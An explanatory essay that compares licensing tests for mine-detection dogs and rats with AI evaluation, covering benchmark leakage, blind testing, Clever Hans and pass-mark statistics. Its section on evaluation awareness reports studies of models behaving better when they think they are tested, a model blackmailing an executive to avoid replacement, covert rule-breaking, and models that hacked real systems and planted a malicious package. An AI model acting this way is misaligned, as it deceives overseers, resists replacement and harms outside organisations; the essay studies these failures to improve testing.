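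The disturbed earth above the buried targets in UNDP's 2024 trial is an obvious false cue for software that looks for mines in drone photographs. Another such trial could include holes dug and refilled with nothing in them.

### Test answers in the training data

A dog or its handler may remember a box they have searched before, so South Sudan's test site should be fenced and open only to authorised people. A handler may look at the test area beforehand but not step into it. IMAS 09.42 also restricted who could see the records, and required that the few people who prepared the boxes have no ties to the organisations being tested.

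In AI, the corresponding problem is leakage. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term for any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. Leakage often occurs because the developer trained the model on web text that included the test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this for four public base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one question from a published test, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it had been in the input.

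By this strict count, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also reproduced a typing error in one of the programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent of HumanEval and 0.8 percent of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

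The lower figure for ERNIE does not measure its true ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The published percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86 percent of the GSM8K questions it had not reproduced, compared with 91 percent overall. On HumanEval it solved all six remaining problems. It may be a good model, or it may have memorised the remaining questions less exactly. An authority could not tell which from these tests, so it could not use the scores for licensing.

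Leakage can also happen within one organisation's data. Survey drones take overlapping photographs, so the same mine appears in several frames. If a developer shuffles the frames and sets some aside for testing, the test will include mines that were also in the training data. Pedersen and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. For mine-detection software, this is another reason to test on fields that supplied none of the training photographs.

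### Fresh, withheld and private tests

The obvious remedy is to write new questions, as in *MMBench-Live* (2026), a continuously evolving benchmark for models that handle both images and text. Altering old questions takes less work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two coding agents did much worse on 89 familiar tasks after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. However, the altered tasks may simply be harder, so these drops do not prove memorisation. Scores on new questions are also hard to compare with last year's, and the questions stop being new once they are published.

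Testers can also publish the tasks but withhold the marking rules from the model, though this does not always work either. In the same study, an automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had stated hidden marking rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, although the rules were not in the instructions or anything it had read during the task. The older Kimi-K3 did so on one. A capable model might guess some of these rules, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the difference between the two versions is hard to explain by guessing alone.

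The authority could instead keep the whole test private and run it itself. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that this prevents leakage but makes independent checking harder. That drawback seems acceptable for licensing, since demining authorities already restrict access to their maps. However, many models run only on the developer's servers, so the authority has to send its test images to the company to get answers. It would need either a copy of the model on its own machines or an enforceable promise that the company will not keep the images.

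Some test makers add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can recognise the test and filter it out of their training data. This works only if developers do the filtering and every copy of the test keeps the string. Without the string, filtering is unreliable when the training data runs to trillions of words.

### Cheap repetition and unknown training

A digital test is much easier to repeat than a dog test. Software can go through 10,000 photographs overnight and again the next night with the contrast lowered, and two versions of a model can take exactly the same test. The tester can also change one thing at a time, for example by erasing the drain from an X-ray to see whether the answer changes. Removing the steel from under a buried mine requires digging, which restarts the soak time. A model also retains nothing from the test, as a dog might, unless somebody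 stores the questions or trains it on them. But the first test can still take time to prepare, because photographing buried mines at known places requires someone to bury them and wait.

Finding out what the model has already seen is harder. South Sudan requires a training record for each dog that lists the dates, the targets, how they were laid and the weather. An examiner can ask for this record and check that the dog has not practised on the test boxes. An AI developer may be unable to provide a similar record, because automated tools collect the training data, which can include copies of test questions that nobody recognises. The researchers detected memorisation in ERNIE because a base model will reproduce text it has memorised. A tester could not use this check on software that only draws marks on photographs, because it cannot produce text.

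A simpler safeguard is for the authority to photograph its test field after the developer hands over a fixed version of the software, so that the photographs cannot have been in the training data. The authority would have to take new photographs for the next version, preferably after moving some of the targets and letting them soak.

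## Keeping the test blind

Even on a well-built site, a dog can find every mine without smelling any of them if it can see or hear someone who knows where they are. The handler may slow down near a target without meaning to, or the examiner may stop talking, and the dog sits in response. The examiner then records a detection that would not happen in a minefield, where nobody knows where the mines are. A blind test prevents this by keeping the positions from everyone the dog can see or hear.

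### Clever Hans

The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse owned by a Mr von Osten in Berlin. In 1904 Hans seemed able to read, spell and do sums, and answered by tapping a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes how a small group of researchers showed the horse cards with numbers on them and asked it to tap each number. Hans was right in 98 percent of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8 percent of the 49 in which nobody present could see the card.

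The arithmetic tests gave the same result. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got three of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the answers.

Pfungst eventually saw that Hans was responding to people's involuntary movements. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly, and the horse started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89 percent of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6 percent when he couldn't.

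A test can easily be less blind than it looks. When Pfungst used an earlier, smaller set of blinders, he was sure in only 25 of 108 tests that Hans could not see the questioner. The horse was right in 24 percent of those. In another 39 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans saw the questioner, and the horse was right in 72 percent of them. Von Osten counted doubtful tests as blind. His method would have given Hans a score of 53 percent on supposedly blind tests, which would look like a real but imperfect ability.

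In another test, the researchers gave the horse 14 dates and asked for the day of the week. It got four right, and its keeper, who happened to be standing there, knew the days for those four. Keeping the answer from the person asking was therefore not enough.

### Who may know where the targets are

Dogs are very good at reading people too. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) reviews how people give targets away. They may hurry past places they know are empty and linger at the others, or go quiet and hold their breath as the dog approaches the target. A dog can also learn the sound of a pocket opening as someone reaches for the reward. Letting the dog off its leash removes some of these cues, and a screen hides people's movements but not the sounds they make.

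| Design | Does the handler know the positions? | Does anyone else the dog or handler can observe know them? |
|---|---|---|
| Unblinded | Yes | Usually |
| Single-blind | No | Yes, the examiner |
| Double-blind | No | No |

Single-blind tests are the most common, but the examiner can still cue the dog, either directly or through the handler. Lazarowski and colleagues consider double-blind testing the only kind that truly reflects real work, and they cite studies in which dogs did worse once researchers introduced it.

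An examiner who knows the positions may also mark the test unfairly. A dog may half sit, or freeze for a moment and move on, and an examiner who knows a mine is there is more likely to accept this as an indication. In one experiment that the review cites, people scored the same video of an animal differently after researchers gave them false information about it. Adding another examiner may not help, because two people with the same expectation can make the same mistake. It helps more to define in advance what counts as a sit and how long it must last.

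On a mine-detection site, a double-blind test mostly requires dividing up the jobs. The people who buried the targets keep the map and stay away. The handler calls each indication, and an examiner who has never seen the map measures its position from the corner of the box. Someone else compares these measurements with the map after the dog has left. South Sudan's rule that an indication must fall within a metre of the target can be applied this way, because the examiner can measure where the dog sat without knowing where the mine is. The organisers also have to keep out anyone else who might know where the targets are, such as a handler whose dog has already searched the same box.

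The usual objection to blind testing is that nobody on the site can tell when to reward the dog. Rewarding every indication may lead the dog to give false ones, while rewarding none may make it lose interest. Trainers can prepare dogs for unrewarded tests by gradually rewarding fewer correct responses. Another solution is to signal the handler from outside. In the experiments in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026), neither the handler nor the operator knew which box held the explosive, and a light showed the handler whether to give the reward.

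The objection is weaker for mine-detection animals than for most others, because they have to work without rewards anyway. GICHD's *Mine Detection Rats* (2016), a study of APOPO's programmes in Angola, Mozambique and Cambodia, explains that handlers in a live minefield cannot tell a correct indication from a false one, so they do not reward the rats there. The rats get their rewards in training sessions at least every third day. A test without rewards is therefore closer to the animal's real work.

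### What handlers' beliefs do

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) reports the most widely discussed experiment on handlers. It involved 18 handlers with dogs trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four rooms twice, for five minutes at a time and in varying order, according to UC Davis Health (2011). None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, so every alert (the police term for an indication) was false.

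One room had nothing added. In another, the researchers put up a piece of paper and told the handlers it marked a target scent. A third contained hidden food and toys to interest the dogs, and the fourth had the paper where the food and toys were hidden. Over the 144 searches, the handlers reported 225 alerts.

The average number of alerts was about the same in every room, so the paper affected where alerts occurred rather than how many there were. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and fewer searches ended without any alert. The paper also influenced the location more than the food and toys did. This is good evidence that a handler's beliefs can determine where a dog "finds" something. It is weaker evidence about how many of the 225 alerts those beliefs caused, because there was no room where the handlers knew there was nothing to find.

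Many handlers were angry about the study. Lit later called it "a real career-ender", according to WSIU, and Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people felt they had been tricked. A legal commentary on animallaw.info treats the result as a warning to police handlers but argues that courts should not use it to dismiss dogs' alerts in general. That seems right, because the experiment had no real targets and so could not measure how often the dogs would have found them.

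DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search* that Lit and colleagues recorded what the handlers called out but not what the dogs did, so nobody knows whether the dogs sat at the paper or the handlers only thought they did. This matters a great deal for science but hardly matters for a licence, because the deminer digs where the handler says.

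DeChant and colleagues ran a follow-up without deceiving anyone about where the targets were. They had 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams search three rooms. The first two rooms had one target each, and the third had none. Half of the handlers knew there were two targets in total, and the others didn't know how many there were. The two groups were about equally likely to call a false alert in the room without a target.

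This is consistent with the earlier study. Knowing that three rooms contain two targets is a much weaker cue than seeing a piece of paper at a particular spot. When asked afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how strongly they had expected a target in the last room. Many teams had also missed one of the first two targets, so a handler who knew the total could reasonably have expected to find another.

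In a second experiment, 53 of the teams did one search with the judge watching and one with the judge facing a wall. Their accuracy was statistically similar in both. DeChant and colleagues call the second search double-blind, but it wasn't strictly so, because the judge was in the room and knew where the target was. The judge was also a researcher who knew about unintentional cues. The result suggests that a careful examiner can watch without revealing much about the target's location, but a colleague who wants the dog to pass may be less careful.

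Many tests are still only single-blind, even in research. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 American teams with two evaluators at every search, both of whom knew where the targets were. They acknowledge that the evaluators may have given unintentional cues. Even with any such cues, none of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met the standard for certification.

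### Blank areas and an undisclosed number

A handler who does not know where the targets are can still make good guesses from how many there are. Suppose every box on a test site contains one mine. Once the dog has found it, the handler can relax, and if the dog reaches the last corner without finding anything, the mine is probably there. Dogs seem to use the same pattern. Lazarowski and colleagues describe a tendency to give false alerts at the last position in a row, where a target becomes more likely with each empty position the dog passes.

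The remedy is to leave some boxes empty and tell nobody on the site how many targets there are. Empty boxes also reveal false alerts that would otherwise be easy to overlook. In DeChant and colleagues' empty room, eight of the 20 professional handlers and 20 of the 39 sport handlers called at least one false alert. Two of the sport handlers did so even though they had already found both targets and knew there were only two. Among the sport dogs, false alerts in the first two rooms came about 20 seconds later in the search than correct ones, possibly because a dog that has found nothing for a while starts to guess.

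Knowing the number of targets affects how teams search as well as the count. In the empty room, sport teams that weren't told the number searched for 69 seconds longer than those that were, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. Nobody knows the number in a minefield, so a test that discloses it measures a different way of searching from the one used in the field.

No test can contain as much empty ground as real work. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) interviewed handlers at two of the three sites where Karpinsky and colleagues ran their tests. One handler described searching 500 cars in a row with no target, and said it was hard to train for that. An examiner can at least vary how long a dog has to search before it finds the first mine.

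### The argument about rats

Smith, a demining specialist, calls mine-detection rats "a scam" in *Using animals as detectors*. Smith has spent time with dog teams in eight countries and thinks well of the well-run ones, but argues that rats' legs are too short for rough ground and that handlers drag them back and forth on a harness because nobody can train them to search freely.

Smith also writes that the people promoting rats will do nothing to prove that the rats are reliable. A test result is some proof, but only if the rat had to smell the explosive to pass. On ground that testers have used before, it could instead follow the scent of people who walked to a mine, or of earlier rats that stopped there. Smith's rules for dogs include precautions against both. Training targets must have no human scent on them, and a second dog checking the first one's work must search in a different pattern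 so that it does not follow the first dog's trail.

Some reuse of ground is hard to avoid. APOPO's training field in Tanzania has permanent boxes with up to four mines in each. In one experiment there, researchers waited at least two weeks before reusing a box and put the scent in a different part of it. The dog handlers whom Sucher and colleagues interviewed thought that earlier teams had left traces in the test rooms, and suggested setting up several similar rooms so that fewer dogs would go through each.

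Smith's objection about free search is doubtful. On open ground, two handlers stand on opposite sides of the box with a rope between them, and the rat walks along it from one to the other. Both handlers then step sideways and send it back. A rat on a rope is probably more likely to cover the whole box than one that wanders freely. But the rope makes blinding more important, because a handler who knew where the mine was could slow the rat as it got there.

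GICHD answers the sceptics by pointing out that the rats have passed the same tests as dogs. National authorities in Mozambique, Angola and Cambodia supervised the tests, and more than 85 percent of the rats passed at the first attempt. GICHD also reports that rats do equally well with a new handler. This is some evidence against private signals between a rat and its trainer, but the horse Clever Hans answered Pfungst as readily as he answered his owner, because both men made the same movements. The study doesn't discuss who knew the target positions or whether testers reused the ground, so cues or trails may have helped some of the rats to pass.

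APOPO's *24 New Mine Detection Rats Arrive in Cambodia* describes a blind test that rats take before leaving Tanzania, in which only independent evaluators know where the targets are. The test is single-blind if the handlers can see the evaluators during it, and double-blind if they cannot.

The tests of APOPO's first 14 rats in Cambodia are a better answer. Fast, Bach and colleagues report in *Mine Detecting Rats Make an Impact in Cambodia* that the Cambodian Mine Action Centre (CMAC), a national demining organisation, tested each rat on its own 400-square-metre area containing six mines. All 14 passed. Because each rat had a separate area, it couldn't follow trails left by earlier rats, but it could still have followed trails left by the people who buried the mines. Every area also had the same number of mines, so a handler who learned the number could have used it. Fast and colleagues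 don't say who knew the number or positions of the mines.

CMAC then had the rats search 53,253 square metres of a real minefield and checked all of that ground with metal detectors. The rats found 11 mines and three other munitions, and the detectors found nothing the rats had missed. Nobody knew where the mines were, so the check was blind without anyone arranging it. People had not used the land for almost 30 years, so they had left no fresh trails to the mines.

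The test was still small, with 14 objects in all, and metal detectors can miss mines that contain very little metal. Fast and the other authors worked for APOPO, and CMAC was both its partner in the project and its examiner. Robert Keeley, replying to Collins (2020) in *BBC:Rats*, a thread on a demining mailing list, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had independently evaluated the rats and published a trial report. A double-blind trial on fresh ground, run by an organisation with no stake in the result, would settle much of the argument and cost little compared with clearing minefields.

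### When a model recognises the test

Software that detects mines in drone photographs can get hints only from the images, not from an examiner's face, and an examiner can deal with those hints through the choice of test photographs. But the people who review the locations it marks need the same blinding as a dog handler. They should not know how many mines the test photographs contain, and preferably not which photographs belong to the test.

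Language models raise another problem, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. AI researchers call this evaluation awareness. Hiding the answers does not prevent it, and a test of an AI agent's conduct often has no secret answer to hide. Everybody knows that the agent should not deceive its operator, but the examiner wants to know whether it will behave the same way at work as it does in the test.

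Animals have this problem to some extent. In one experiment, APOPO's rats were about equally accurate in sessions with and without rewards, as long as the ground looked the same. When researchers hoed the ground for the unrewarded sessions to make it look like a working minefield, accuracy fell, presumably because the rats had learned what the ground looked like where they got food. Handlers react to tests too. Lazarowski and colleagues cite a study in which dogs were slower and gave more false alarms at formal certifications than at informal ones, and another in which dogs with anxious handlers found targets faster.

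But an animal that recognises a test site still has to smell the mine, because once the examiner has removed the other cues, knowing that it is a test does not tell the animal where the mine is. A model can pass a test of conduct without detecting anything hidden, if it has learned what tests look like and how a well-behaved model acts in them. It can then act differently elsewhere, and as the rats show, it does not need anything like a plan to do so.

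In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness by asking models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which is the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is unfortunate because a licence would matter most for agents.

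That experiment shows what models can do when asked, but they also raise the subject unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, found remarks about being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from automated audits. This is a minimum, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

The most important question for a licence is whether a system behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 the job of handling email at an invented company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in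 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

The model sorted those two sets of runs itself, so they may have differed in other ways. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues addressed this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by changing how much a model's reasoning referred to being tested. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the reasoning referred to a test and more common when it did not. In their main result, training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the model mention tests more often, so some of that improvement may not carry over to real work.

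The effect on a test score is simple to calculate. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent breaks a safety rule in 2 percent of tasks that it takes for tests and 10 percent of those that it takes for real work. If it recognises 80 percent of the examiner's tasks as tests, the examiner will measure

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

At work, where the system treats every task as real, the rate is 10 percent. Testing more tasks would not close the gap, and would only make the examiner more confident in the 3.6 percent figure.

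An examiner should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and score those runs separately. If too few runs remain, the examiner should report that the test was uninformative. For example, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo gave no formal assessment. The models discussed here are all older ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect more capable models to be worse at recognising tests.

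How much blinding matters depends on the task. If a model passes a test of finding tumours on scans, that is still good evidence that it can find them, because recognising the test won't help it find a tumour it cannot detect. A pass is weaker evidence for tasks the model could do correctly but might not outside the test, such as following safety rules or reporting its own mistakes.

### Mistaking real systems for a test

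A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during exercises meant to measure their hacking ability. The instructions described the environment as simulated, but a setup error had left the models connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

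Anthropic blamed the models as well as the faulty set-up. The models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. In these cases the models were wrong about where they were, and being honest about their actions did not protect the organisations they had attacked.

Telling a model that it is in a simulation may make it careless, and the result is then a poor guide to how it would act if it believed its actions had consequences. A realistic test gives a better measurement, but it may also teach developers' models that realistic surroundings are often fake. In either case, the examiner cannot rely on the model to tell a test from real use, and has to check independently, before the test starts, that the model cannot reach anything outside the test. Dog handlers in demining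 likewise stand in a cleared lane whether or not the dog can tell a training box from a minefield.

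## Setting the pass mark and the number of targets

A blind test on a well-built site gives a reliable count of finds, misses and false alarms. Before the test, the authority has to decide how many targets to bury and which counts will earn a licence. Where the published rules for mine-detection animals limit misses, they allow none, but they use so few targets that an animal that regularly misses mines still has a fair chance of passing.

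### The pass rules compared

South Sudan has the fullest published rule. The National Mine Action Authority requires at least three test items for each dog, all found to within a metre, and allows three false indications. A team also fails if the handler works unsafely, cannot control the dog or uses force on it, for example with a spiked collar. A dog that scratches at the ground above a target fails too, presumably because it might set off a real mine. (Rats may scratch because they are too light to set one off.)

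In April 2025, twelve of APOPO's dogs passed a test in Cambodia that allowed each dog one false indication per box and required it to indicate within 1.25 metres of a target. The earlier Cambodian test that Fast and colleagues describe required each rat to find six mines. APOPO's own test, which rats take before they leave Tanzania, allows no misses or false alarms.

Britain's rules for dogs that search buildings and vehicles for bombs are a useful comparison. Under the UK government's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021), dogs from private security firms make four searches and may give no more than two false alarms in total. In the table, "not given" means the published description of the test has no figure.

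| Test | Targets per animal | Area | Misses allowed | False alarms allowed | Accepted distance | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan, dogs, 2025 | At least 3 | 400–800 m² | 0 | 3 | 1 m | Retest after the cause is corrected |
| Cambodia, dogs, April 2025 | Not given | 400 m² | Not given | 1 per 100 m² box | 1.25 m | Not given |
| Cambodia, APOPO's first rats | 6 | 400 m² | 0 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
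| APOPO's internal test, rats | Not given | Not given | 0 | 0 | Not given | Not given |
| UK, explosives dogs | Not given | Four searches | Not given | 2 | Not given | One retest within 60 days |

The Cambodian dogs had more room for error, because a circle with a radius of 1.25 metres covers 56 percent more ground than one with a radius of a metre. The right distance to accept depends on what the deminer does next. South Sudanese deminers investigate at least 1.25 metres around each indication, so a dog that only just passes on distance will still lead them to the mine, with 25 centimetres to spare.

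A limit on false alarms is hard to interpret without knowing how many things on the site might cause one. The British rules are clearer about this than the demining rules. In every search, the assessor puts out at least two distracting items or smells and touches or disturbs at least six other places. The dog therefore encounters at least 32 planned distractions over four searches, and it fails if it gives three false alarms.

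The Lebanon Mine Action Center sets no figure but requires dogs and handlers to have "performed convincingly" before they take on a task. It also has an unusual rule for searches at work, which count only if the handler is confident enough to walk on the ground after a second dog has searched it. Handlers would be risking their own legs, so they have a strong reason to be honest about their dogs. But they can be confident and wrong, and an authority cannot compare one handler's confidence with another's.

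APOPO (2025) announced in December that 20 of the 24 rats it had brought to Cambodia had passed the national test. These were all the rats meant for the minefields, as APOPO had set the other four aside in advance to give demonstrations at its visitor centre. The announcement omits the number of targets and whether any rat needed a second attempt, so readers cannot tell whether the rats were excellent or the test was easy.

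### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an animal misses each target with the same probability *m*, and that missing one target makes it neither more nor less likely to miss the next. Its chance of finding all *n* targets is then (1 − *m*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a perfect score becomes. The examiner can therefore work out the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only one time in 20:

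*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate. For six targets, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 percent.

| Targets, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 748 | 0.4% |

A dog that finds six out of six targets probably misses less than 39 percent of mines. Most such dogs are presumably much better than that, but the test alone cannot rule out one that is nearly that bad. With South Sudan's minimum of three targets, even a perfect score cannot rule out a dog that misses more than half. Above about 20 targets, the upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score is close to three divided by the number of targets, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many targets.

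A small test is much better at identifying an animal that cannot smell mines at all. In South Sudan, a dog with three targets to find can give at most six indications and still pass. A dog that indicated at six random places in 400 square metres would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of coming within a metre of all three targets. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the dog can detect mines, but it gives little information about how often the dog will find them.

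The formula also makes the test look stronger than it is, because the targets are rarely independent. They usually lie in the same soil, and the dog searches for them on the same day. Suppose a dog finds 98 percent of mines in dry ground and 60 percent in damp ground, and spends half its working days on each. Over the year it misses 21 percent. If the test falls on a dry day, the dog has an 89 percent chance of finding six out of six. Tripling the number of targets would lower that only to 70 percent, because the extra targets would be in dry ground too. Six targets spread over three days in different weather would be more informative than 18 on one morning.

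The targets must also be representative of the mines in the field. If every test mine is buried five centimetres deep, the bound applies only to mines at that depth, however many of them the dog finds.

An authority can pool the results of several animals to learn about the group. The 14 rats that Fast and colleagues describe found 84 mines between them without a miss, which puts the bound on their average miss rate at 3.5 percent. That is good evidence that APOPO's training works, but much weaker evidence about any one rat. If 13 of the rats had been perfect and the other had only a 70 percent chance of finding each mine, all 14 would still have passed 12 percent of the time.

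### The chance that a poor animal passes

The same arithmetic gives the chance that an animal with a known detection rate will pass. These figures are for a test in which a single miss means failure.

| True detection rate | 3 targets | 6 targets | 6 targets, one retest | 20 targets | 59 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 22% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 78% | 12% | 0.2% |
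| 99% | 97% | 94% | 99.7% | 82% | 55% |

A rule of no misses is much weaker than it sounds when a test has so few targets. A dog that misses three mines in ten is clearly unfit for clearance, but it would pass the three-target test about a third of the time. A dog that misses one in ten would pass the six-target test slightly more than half the time.

On a long test, the same rule becomes too harsh. A dog that finds 99 percent of mines would fail the 59-target test almost half the time. The authority could allow a few misses and bury more targets to make up for them. One miss in 93 targets, or two in 124, gives the same 5 percent bound as none in 59. The same dog would pass the 93-target test 76 percent of the time and the 124-target test 87 percent of the time.

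No authority in the table has published a rule of this kind, and such a rule would be awkward to defend. If a licensed dog later missed a mine and someone lost a leg, the authority would have to explain why it had approved a dog that missed two targets in its test. A short test with no misses is easier to explain, although it provides much less evidence.

### Retests

A retest helps unreliable dogs pass, as well as good dogs that were unlucky the first time. With six targets and one retest, the chance of passing rises from 53 to 78 percent for a dog that finds 90 percent of mines, and from 12 to 22 percent for a dog that finds 70 percent. The chances keep rising with each attempt, and after five the 70 percent dog has a 47 percent chance of passing at least once.

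These figures assume that nothing changes between attempts, but South Sudan tries to ensure that something does. After a failure, the organisation should correct the cause and confirm that the correction worked, and it must submit the dog's training records and a successful internal test. If the handler was leaving gaps between search lines and has since stopped, the first result no longer describes the team, and a fresh start is fair. But the cause of a miss is often unclear, and an organisation under pressure to deploy can always report that the dog had a bad day. The rule also sets no maximum number of attempts.

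The UK government is stricter. A team that fails loses the rest of its licence and may retake the test once, within 60 days and at full cost. The handler must bring the assessor's written reasons for the failure to the retest, and normally faces the same assessor. A team that fails again cannot do operational work, although the dog and the handler may each try again with a new partner.

A limit on attempts is useful, but the authority should also keep the earlier results. If a dog finds five of six targets on its first attempt and all six on its second, and nothing about the dog has changed in between, its combined score is 11 out of 12. Recording only the second attempt would give the dog a perfect score despite the missed target.

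### Why authorities accept so few targets

The main reason is that a larger test needs more munitions, land and time. Each target is a real munition that has to lie in the ground for at least three months. At the Cambodian spacing of six mines in 400 square metres, 59 targets would need almost 4,000 square metres, and 748 would need about five hectares. APOPO's survey dogs cover up to 2,000 square metres a day, so each dog would need at least two days for the first test and 25 for the second. The authority could bury the mines closer together, but the test ground would then be unlike any minefield the dog was likely to search.

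The British scheme partly avoids this problem by testing the dog's sense of smell separately. Assessors present the explosives on stands set out in a line or a circle, and this part takes about an hour per dog, excluding breaks. The four searches test whether the dog and handler can work through a real place. A mine authority could similarly use soil samples on stands to test a dog on many more targets than it could bury. This could add to the field test but not replace it, because it would not show whether the dog walks over every part of a field.

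Another reason is that the authority usually knows something about the dog already. Suppose that of every 100 dogs presented by an organisation that trains well, 90 find 98 percent of mines and ten find only 70 percent. About 81 of the dogs pass a six-target test, and only one of those is likely to be poor. If a careless organisation presents 50 of each kind, about 50 pass, about six of them poor. Dogs from both organisations hold the same licence, but a licensed dog from the careless one is about eight times as likely to be poor.

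This is a good argument for reading the training records before the test, as South Sudan and the UK do. A record of 300 blind trials with one miss would be better evidence than any field test in the table. But the organisation that wrote the record wants the dog to pass, so an examiner would have to attend some of the sessions unannounced before accepting the record as evidence.

Authorities also check animals after licensing them. South Sudan runs its own check every three months and keeps it as similar to the original test as possible. If a dog finds three targets in the first test and three more in each of the next three checks, it has found 12 in a row, and the upper bound on its miss rate falls from 63 to 22 percent. In Cambodia, deminers with metal detectors searched all the ground again for the first three months after the rats had passed. A second animal may also search the same land.

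With these safeguards, a short test is a reasonable way to screen out animals that should never enter a minefield. It does not measure a detection rate, so an authority should not describe a dog that found three out of three targets as 100 percent reliable.

### Trading misses against false alarms

A detector can usually miss fewer targets if it is allowed to raise more false alarms. With dogs, the handler controls part of this trade-off. A dog may slow down and sniff hard at a spot without sitting. The British rules call this "interest" and let the handler decide whether to report it. Reported interest counts as a find or a false alarm, and ignored interest counts as a miss if there was a target.

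The pass rule affects whether a handler calls a doubtful spot. In South Sudan, a team fails if it misses one target, but its first three false indications are not penalised, so a sensible handler will call every doubtful spot until the three are used up. Under a rule of no misses and no false alarms, either calling or ignoring a doubtful spot could fail the team. A handler who usually calls doubtful spots at work may ignore them in such a test, or the reverse, and the examiner would then be measuring behaviour that the team never shows in a minefield.

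The American trials that Karpinsky and colleagues ran with explosives dogs fit this pattern. The group of teams with the best detection results also had the highest rate of false alerts, 15 percent in realistic searches and 13 percent in standard ones. The groups consisted of different teams at different sites, so the link may have another cause. But an authority that looked only at detection would have ranked that group first and missed its high rate of false alerts.

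For mine clearance, South Sudan's choice to be strict on misses and lenient on false alarms seems right, because a missed mine can kill someone. A false alarm makes a deminer investigate about five square metres. In a 2005 study of manual clearance, GICHD found that deminers cleared about 15 to 20 square metres a day, although their organisations claimed 50. Fast and colleagues use 40. A false alarm therefore takes up between an eighth and a third of one deminer's day. If a dog gave three false alarms in every 400 square metres at work, deminers would investigate less than 4 percent of the ground because of them.

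The balance is different when another method has already done the main search. APOPO also trains rats to smell tuberculosis in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. *Using giant African pouched rats to detect human tuberculosis* describes a programme in Tanzania that gave rats samples clinics had already examined under a microscope. In 2009 the clinics found the disease in 1,335 of 10,523 patients. The rats picked out 898 more, and a second microscope examination confirmed 620 of them. Ten rats detected an average of 86 percent of positive samples and correctly ignored 93 percent of negative ones.

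A mine-detection rat that found 86 percent of mines would leave one in seven in the ground, yet it would still have a 40 percent chance of passing the six-mine test. In tuberculosis screening, the same detection rate is useful because every patient the rats find is one the clinic had missed, and a false alarm leads only to another look through a microscope. The pass mark therefore has to suit the task as well as the animal. A dog that checks land after deminers have cleared it could reasonably have a lower pass mark than a dog that searches first.

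### The 99.6 percent standard

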